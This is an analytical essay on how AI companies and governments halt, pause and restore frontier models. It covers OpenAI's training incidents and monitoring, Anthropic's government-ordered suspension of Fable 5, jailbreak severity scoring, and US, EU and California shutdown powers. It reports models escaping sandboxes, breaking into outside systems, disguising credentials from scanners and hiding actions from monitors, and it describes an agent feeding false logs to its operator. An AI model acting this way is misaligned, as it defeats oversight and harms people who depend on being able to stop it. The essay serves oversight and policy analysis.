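A month after OpenAI announced the rule, a model in training used a gap in its environment's internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said that an expected automatic stop had not happened, which caused "confusion" about whether the run was supposed to end, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

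If this was a highest-priority alert that nobody had cleared, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours earlier. Detection had worked well, but the staff seem to have counted on an automatic stop, and when it didn't happen they weren't sure whether to act themselves.

If a rule relies on people to stop an activity, the activity keeps running when they hesitate or don't answer the pager. To make halting the default, the company needs a software timer that stops the job unless a person intervenes. Control Room makes this easier. Monitors can now either raise an alert or pause a job themselves, depending on the risk, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to CIOL, the job's own program may keep running after such a stop, but it gets no more output from the model.

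OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack with its newer monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Even if staff had used their full half hour, they would have had more than a day left before the break-in. Diario TI cautions that this is the company's own reconstruction, without published independent validation. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after that attack, so detecting it in a replay is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch other kinds of attack.

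### Anthropic's opposite burden of proof

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming that a jailbreak of its public models belonged to the most severe class. An example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The promise doesn't require Anthropic to act before it confirms the severity, and it sets no deadline for doing so. A preliminary mitigation could also be much milder than a halt.

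Anthropic has good reason to confirm these reports first, because anyone can submit one. If Claude went offline whenever staff couldn't refute a report within half an hour, a prankster or a competitor could shut it down with a web form. Alarms from a company's own monitors are harder to fake. However, confirmation takes time, and an attack on a power grid may continue while staff look for proof. Staff could apply a less disruptive restriction as soon as a report looks credible, such as blocking the subject it concerns, and keep the stronger measures for confirmed cases.

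Anthropic also put the burden of proof on those who wanted a pause in its work on new models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. This is reasonable as long as the safeguards work, but an anomaly is often the first sign that a safeguard has failed.

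About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had itself paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents Anthropic reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The dates suggest that the pause was already under way when Anthropic said it didn't need one. The August statement is consistent with the pause if it referred to a broader one, but this would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had disclosed the pause at the same time.

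### Who decides, and under what pressure

OpenAI's published rule lists three teams but does not specify who decides if they disagree. One is the research team, whose members may understand the run best but may also lose weeks of work if it stops. A company could avoid such disputes by letting anyone on call order a halt and requiring approval from someone outside the research team to resume. Under this policy, the team leader in O'Brien and colleagues' antiviral story would not have had to act without permission.

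OpenAI and Anthropic both face strong commercial pressure. Axios reports that both were preparing to list their shares, and that their different approaches to safety could put them on different release schedules. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety mattered more than any company's momentum, though he also expected to release new models soon. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted and how strong it was would depend partly on market pressure.

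Managers can weaken a default-halt rule without overruling anyone. They can classify fewer alerts as highest priority, or accept a plausible explanation as "conclusive" when the half hour is nearly up. A company can detect this if it records how staff cleared each alert and has someone else recheck a sample later.

An advance commitment gives staff something to point to when a colleague wants to carry on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing a model's development at the "Critical" threshold, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On August 7, OpenAI said only that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. It still paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release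 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This applied the reasoning behind halting by default to a model's capabilities, since the work had to stop although nobody had proved the danger.

Companies can also rewrite their commitments. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, but a promise is worth less if the company revises it just as it starts to constrain what the company does. The law can make such revisions somewhat harder. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the companies largely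 write the frameworks themselves, so this requirement doesn't oblige a company to withdraw a faulty model unless its framework says it will.

### Delaying a release and withdrawing a model

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had conditions for halting deployment plans. METR describes these as commitments to stop deploying models if worrying capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are in place. Eight companies had conditions for halting development. The comparison had no separate item for withdrawing a model that the public already uses.

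All three companies tied their conditions to what a model can do. OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and it required safeguards during development for a model with "Critical" capabilities. Google DeepMind defined capability levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic used capability thresholds to decide when it had to strengthen its protections. If later tests showed that a released model had crossed one of these thresholds, the company might have to restrict or withdraw it.

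An unexplained anomaly would not by itself trigger a halt condition based on dangerous capabilities. If a model starts opening files unrelated to users' tasks, staff know that something is wrong, but not whether the model could help build a weapon. A policy for withdrawing models over anomalies would need different triggers, such as a specified kind of behaviour that stays unexplained past a set time limit.

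Holding back a new model is much easier than shutting down a deployed one. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. The decision may have cost OpenAI revenue, but no customer depended on the model yet.

### OpenAI's four pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work at least four times in 2026.

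| Pause | What stopped | What OpenAI did before resuming | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running research model, before July 20 | Employees' access to the model | Built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions | Limited internal access |
| After the Hugging Face attack, July | Frontier models in research clusters, in runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Reviewed each job and tightened controls | Job by job, starting with a limited way to run code |
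| August announcement | Reinforcement learning for two weeks, on the latest models meant for release | Hardened its research systems and expanded monitoring | Largest planned run still on hold on August 18 |
| September breach | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models | Had agents try to break out, then repaired what they found | On October 1, with internet access barred |

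None of these pauses seems to have interrupted the public service. OpenAI said in a newsletter that the August measures were not a pause on customer-facing products. The September pause lasted 11 days, and the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, mentions only reinforcement learning and "internal inference". OpenAI could therefore spend those 11 days looking for weaknesses without cutting off customers. A company that had halted a public model would be under much more pressure to bring it back.

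### Evidence for resuming

The pause of the long-running model is a useful example of how to test a model before restoring access. In one evaluation, the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

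OpenAI turned these failures into tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines without good reason, and an outside reviewer might have graded that more harshly. OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the recreated environment is imperfect.

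Staff can run this kind of test without knowing what caused the failure. They need examples of the failure and a way to check whether the safeguards would now catch it.

In September, OpenAI did not resume training as soon as it had fixed the configuration error that let the model reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it set teams of agents to break out of their environments, and they found more weaknesses, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI said the exercise had revealed no way for agents to get online easily and hide what they were doing from its monitors. This is a lower standard than showing that no agent can escape, because it relies on the monitors to detect an escape and on somebody to stop the run, which is the step that failed in September.

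Outsiders could not confirm much of this. On October 22, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. For a public model, whose users bear much of the risk, it would be reasonable to require such verification before the model returns to full service.

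Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should last long enough for a company to meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Staff could simply wait out a fixed period. But the standard can't always require staff to find the cause, because sometimes they never will. Anthropic, for example, never managed to reproduce one of its 2025 bugs in Sonnet 4. A more practical standard would require that the symptom no longer appears in replays, that monitors would quickly catch it if it returned, and that staff have rehearsed stopping the model again.

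The standard for resuming should often be stricter than the standard for halting. In the previous section's example, the company should halt at a 2 percent chance of danger, or at 6.7 percent if a false halt would also lose customers' trust. In the second case, most of that trust is already lost once the company halts, so it should resume only when the chance falls below 2 percent. If the chance is 4 percent, the company shouldn't halt a running model, but it shouldn't restart one it has already halted either.

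### A gradual return

A company can send a small share of requests to the restored model and increase it step by step. Suppose the service receives 1,000 requests a minute and staff start with 1 percent of them. If a fault spoils 0.8 percent of answers, they have a 95 percent chance of encountering it within 37 minutes, provided they check every answer and can recognise a bad one. If the danger is a harmful answer once in a million requests, reaching the same 95 percent chance would take almost seven months. A gradual return therefore protects users well against common faults but gives little information about rare, serious ones.

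Restoring everything at once can also break a service that was otherwise ready. An incident report on OpenAI's status page describes a circuit breaker that had paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and temporarily removed several inference engines from service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes and affected many models. Among the major ones, GPT-4o mini was hit hardest. Before ending a halt, staff should discard queued instructions that no longer apply, including any tasks that agents were waiting to carry out.

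If the cause is still unknown, a company may be able to restore only part of the service, starting with the functions that people need most and that could do the least damage. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its more secure environments first, and now requires research jobs that use agents to have an approved *safety case*, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. A company that had halted a public model could bring back ordinary chat but keep tools switched off, or restore tools only for customers who have a person approve each action.

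A month without incidents while a function is disabled is weak evidence that the company can safely restore it. If agents cause no trouble without internet access, staff still don't know how they would behave with it. Staff can test the function in a closed environment with simulated websites, though the model may detect that the sites aren't real. If they still can't explain the anomaly that triggered the halt, they have to choose between restoring the function with closer monitoring, going back to an older model, and withdrawing the function for good. Setting a date for that decision when the halt begins keeps a temporary limit from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed it.

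## Shutdown ordered by a government

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all its users for 19 days. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* describes this as apparently the first time a leading AI company had taken a public model offline on the US government's instruction. Italy forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, but only within Italy.

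### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. According to NDTV, Anthropic said it had roughly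 90 minutes to comply, but the company's statements of June 12 and June 30 don't include that figure. The June 30 statement does say that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day and left its other models running.

Although the order was about foreigners, Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign network addresses would not have satisfied the order, because an address shows only roughly where someone is, and a French engineer in Chicago would still have had access. When a request came through another firm's product, Anthropic might not have known who the user was.

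In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order more narrowly, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people in case another order came. Keeping a list of verified organisations is much less intrusive. Mythos 5 returned this way on June 26, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations.

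The order might have caused far less disruption if it had restricted a topic instead of a group of people. Anthropic already had classifiers that sent risky security questions to an older model, so it could have sent every question about computer security there without knowing anyone's nationality. Officials may have distrusted this option because somebody had just bypassed those classifiers. But a ban on foreigners was also a poor match for the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

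### What Anthropic knew that day and what it found later

On June 12, Anthropic had only verbal evidence from the government of a possible narrow jailbreak. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In that report, Fable 5 had identified a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It called the order a misunderstanding.

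The government did not publish its reasons at the time. Hindustan Times reported that Commerce officials did not immediately answer reporters' questions. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised security concerns about Anthropic's best models with senior officials. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose if the models went offline, but it also sells its own models.

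Outsiders had another possible explanation for the order in those first days. On June 10, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed that he and his collaborators had obtained restricted material on hacking, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. If true, this was broader than what was in the report Anthropic had seen. Nothing public connects his claim to the order.

By June 30, Anthropic had confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail it had not mentioned on June 12. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small, older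 Anthropic model.

Anthropic also trained the new classifier with the government's help. By the company's own account, the classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time but produces more false flags. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

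All these test results come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to an independent judgement, but it is available only through Anthropic. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because its own experts praised the safeguards that were in place when it issued the order. But strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, so the order may have been reasonable when officials first saw the report.

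Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The quoted parts of his letter concern Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments and do not explain why Fable 5 had seemed dangerous. The article describes the Amazon finding as information on how to conduct a cyberattack, a harsher description than Anthropic's, but it also criticises the government for acting without a predictable process. It discloses that a member of the DeepLearning.AI team sits on Amazon's board.

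If Anthropic's results are right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have got the same help from a model that was still available. Officials could not be sure of this on June 12, which may justify a short halt. The earlier figures assumed that a dangerous cause does 50 units of harm an hour and a halt does 1. If officials thought there was a 10 percent chance that the technique unlocked hacking abilities no other model had, a one-day halt would do 24 units of harm and prevent an expected 120. If a day of testing then lowered the chance to 1 percent, another 17 days would do 408 units of harm and prevent an expected 204.

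Trying the same tasks on other models is quick, and Anthropic said it had already done so on the evening of the order. Checking whether the technique also worked on harder tasks would have taken longer. Even so, it is hard to see why the whole public service had to stay offline while engineers trained a classifier for one narrow technique.

### What businesses and other governments lost

Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that teams lost access overnight with no warning and no recourse. Chandrakant Agrawal of AppSquadz warned that a sudden restriction could disrupt entire business processes redesigned around AI. Neither executive put a figure on the losses, and Hua's study found no clear loss among programmers who had used Fable 5. Their warnings are more convincing when applied to a future halt of a model that businesses have used for years.

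The suspension may have done more lasting damage to foreign customers' trust. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation. According to Hindustan Times, the EU said the episode reinforced "Europe's need for technological sovereignty". India accounts for about 6 percent of the use of Claude's consumer service, more than any country except the United States, and the founder of the Indian company Soket AI called the suspension proof that India should develop its own models. He would benefit from investment in Indian models, but his reasoning is sound up to a point. A company in Bangalore that switches to an Indian model no longer has to worry about a shutdown ordered by the US government, though the Indian government might order one too.

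Fable 5 was also more restricted when it returned. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that it refused basic questions about biology and handled fewer programming tasks. Anthropic said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately.

Anthropic also promised designated government officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. A check before release disrupts the public much less than a suspension, but it can't replace an emergency power, since people will keep finding jailbreaks after a release.

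### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. On June 30, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies them to this case using Anthropic's own findings.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The reported jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
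| Capability gain | Attackers can do more than they could with tools they already have | None, because weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth of capability gain | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Apparently low, with a few minor vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Uncertain, with one demonstration of an exploit |
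| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find the technique | Low while only a few organisations knew it |

Anthropic published a fuller draft after the models returned. It turns the criteria into a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score each criterion and add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may then raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if the company can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if someone could combine it with another known weakness to do more damage.

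A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest possible rating, regardless of its breadth or ease of use. Based on Anthropic's findings, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would get this rating.

Whether a technique scores zero for capability gain depends on how hard the testers tried. The Amazon researchers obtained minor vulnerabilities, but the same technique might have worked on more dangerous tasks they never attempted. If assessors score only the examples in the report, they could give a zero to a technique that would help an expert attack a bank. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos. That is a stronger claim than saying the examples were harmless, and outsiders would need to run their own tests to confirm it.

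The score also depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic's draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them nothing because ordinary scanners detect it. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding whether to halt one model, since a halt can't take away what attackers already have. But if every company's models improve together, each company can point to the others and rate its own jailbreaks as harmless, even while attackers as a whole become much more capable.

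*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. If officials and Anthropic had used a similar scale in June, officials would have had to say what they thought attackers gained, and Anthropic could have answered with a test. The scale, which Anthropic calls an early draft, covers only jailbreaks related to hacking and would be of little use for an anomaly that nobody can explain.

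### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

On June 12, Anthropic also said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers began to apply on August 2, 2026, about a month after Fable 5 returned.

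The Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk (roughly, one that could affect the whole Union). The article doesn't repeat this condition for withdrawing a model, which it allows where "necessary and appropriate". But general EU law still requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would probably need strong evidence for a withdrawal too.

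The process suits disputes that can wait a few weeks. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the company and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, but the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

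### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a House bill, would give the secretary of homeland security emergency powers. The details here come from the sponsor's draft of July 13, ten days before the bill's introduction.

The draft bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each new model counts as a separate technology, Fable 5 would not have met the revenue requirement, because it earned nothing in 2025. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions every year, and the secretary could use an update to avoid that result.

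Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. The draft calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which resembles the plan by O'Brien and colleagues. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

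The secretary could issue an order after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. This could be any of the following, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- the model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
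- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

This list is both too narrow and too broad. A jailbreak that gives a terrorist instructions for a weapon might not count until ten people had died. But an agent that ignores a customer's instruction and reorganises some files could arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, although nobody would want the government to shut down its model for that. The bill requires orders to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out the most absurd uses, but officials would still have a lot of discretion.

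The bill's exception for testing could exclude some of the most alarming cases. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but it is unclear whether the bill would cover a repeat of that attack.

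A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for example through an inspection. Keeping the weights would make a mistaken order easier to reverse.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to respond. If the secretary didn't respond, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in effect during reconsideration, and the draft sets no expiration date for orders. The secretary could therefore keep a model offline for a week without answering the company's objections.

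A company that defies a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. If the company earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. If it earns $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 15 percent of its daily revenue, and keeping the model online might still be profitable. The government could then ask a court to compel the company to obey.

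As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before that Congress ended on January 3. He had just been elected to the House Democrats' leadership, which might help the bill in the next Congress if it failed in that one.

### California's proposal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies consulted four outside experts and produced a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* that November.

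The agencies recommend that the state be able to order an immediate halt if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would stand while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

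The developer would have the first chance to contain the problem. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the state would step in only in exceptional cases where the company couldn't or wouldn't act, and that a complete shutdown would be a last resort. Companies would need to work out procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test these procedures and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

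Officials can use an emergency power only if they hear about the emergency in time. California law currently gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and H.R. 9917 would do the same. Grok's offensive posts continued for 16 hours, so a company could report a similar incident two weeks after it ended. California's agencies recommend cutting the deadline to 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent. Even these deadlines are too slow for an agent that does most of its damage in its first few hours, so officials would mostly have to rely on the company to act first.

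The recommendations have no legal force, and California has no such shutdown power. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

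Congress could still limit what California may do. As introduced, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but the text of that version had not appeared by late November.

| Power | Status in late November 2026 | What officials need | While the company challenges it |
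|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force since August 2 | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | Stands unless a court suspends it |
| H.R. 9917 | In a House committee | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | Stands during reconsideration |
| California's recommendations | Not yet a bill | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Stands unless a court blocks it |

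On the public evidence, Fable 5 would probably not have met the conditions in either American proposal. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, nobody had died, and Anthropic's results suggest that no catastrophe was imminent. The Commerce Department could act only because its export control powers don't require it to show that a model has caused an incident.

### The case for an outside power

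A company that considers only its own losses may refuse to halt a dangerous model, or wait too long. An official who can order a halt doesn't have to share that reluctance. Officials may also know things the company doesn't. For example, if an intelligence agency learns that a hostile group is using a model to plan an attack, it may be unable to tell the company everything it knows.

Supporters also argue that companies can't be trusted to have a working switch. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in a release that no existing law guarantees that the developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. In the same release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to car brakes, which make it possible to drive fast. He expects companies that can control their agents to sell more of them. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to build the controls even without the bill,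 but they may build them badly if nobody tests them.

A law can require a company to maintain a working shutdown switch and rehearse using it, without letting officials decide when to use it. This requirement would help in any emergency, including one in which the company wants to shut down a model but can't. It also gives politicians much less opportunity for abuse than the power to order shutdowns. If Congress can't agree on emergency orders, it could pass this requirement alone.

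### The case against it

The Fable 5 order shows how weak the evidence for a government shutdown can be. Anthropic received a letter without an explanation and had to infer the reason from conversations and a report. It argued that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a model, because applying that standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That may be an exaggeration, but Anthropic is right that other companies' models could do the same things and remained available. An order that stops only one of several equally capable models punishes its developer and does little to protect the public.

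Secret reasons also make political abuse hard to rule out. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still fighting over the label in court when the June order came. There is no public evidence that the order was retaliation, and the government lifted it after Anthropic changed its safeguards. But a company in that position can't easily tell whether an order is a security measure or a punishment. California's plan could raise similar suspicions, because Newsom is a likely presidential candidate and presents the plan as an alternative to President Trump's policy.

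Government officials, like a company's safety officer, may halt models too readily, because the public will blame them more for a disaster than for an unnecessary halt. Giving officials the final decision could therefore reduce failures to halt dangerous models but increase unnecessary halts.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. Deciding what to stop is especially difficult for a general-purpose model. An order to shut down "Claude" could mean one version, every version, the chat app or the copies that cloud companies run for hospitals. The vaguer the order, the more a frightened company will switch off to be safe. Anthropic's worldwide suspension was an example of such caution, although the order was clear about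 whom it barred.

A shutdown power could also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in another company's model, which led to a 19-day suspension. A developer that expects a similar suspension may give outside testers less access, and a less scrupulous competitor could exaggerate a minor finding to try to get a rival's model shut down. An independent test before an order, or within a day after it, would reduce both problems.

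The objections mostly concern how officials use the power, so a well-written law could answer many of them. It could require officials to give written reasons and to show the company the evidence within a day, and it could end each order after a few days unless a court or technical panel renewed it. H.R. 9917 offers some protection by requiring the secretary to explain each order to Congress. But it would also exempt companies' confidential information from freedom of information laws, so the public might never see the evidence. California's rule that officials must use the least restrictive measure protects users better than anything in the June order, provided that judges can review the measure quickly.

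### When an order is not enough

Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, but an order is of little use if the company can't stop the model. Governments might then want to cut off the electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough.

The paper considers a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable machines after its developer has lost the ability to shut it down. Its authors identify five ways an order to cut power to such a system could fail. For example, investigators may not find the right building, the data centre may have backup power, or officials may disagree about who has the authority to act. If the companies involved don't cooperate, the realistic route is through the courts. In a much worse emergency, the authors expect that officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

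A government's power to order a shutdown would help if the developer were unwilling to act or if people couldn't quickly agree that they had lost control. It would do little if the developer had lost control of the machines or if the AI had taken over the systems needed to relay the order. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures may occur together, because a capable AI could deceive the people responsible and falsify the records they rely on. In their hypothetical example, the firm running a hacking agent sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs.

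They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this by requiring companies to maintain a working switch and checking that they comply. But the bill would not cover the mid-sized firm in their example if it earned less than $500 million from its agent. The bill might cover the developer that licensed the model to the firm, but the developer has no control over the agent. California's plan comes closer by involving cloud providers, which could disconnect rented machines, though according to Al Bayan the state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to stop. A judge could order the data centre's operator to disconnect the agent, but it would continue breaking into hospitals and utilities while the lawyers prepared their case.
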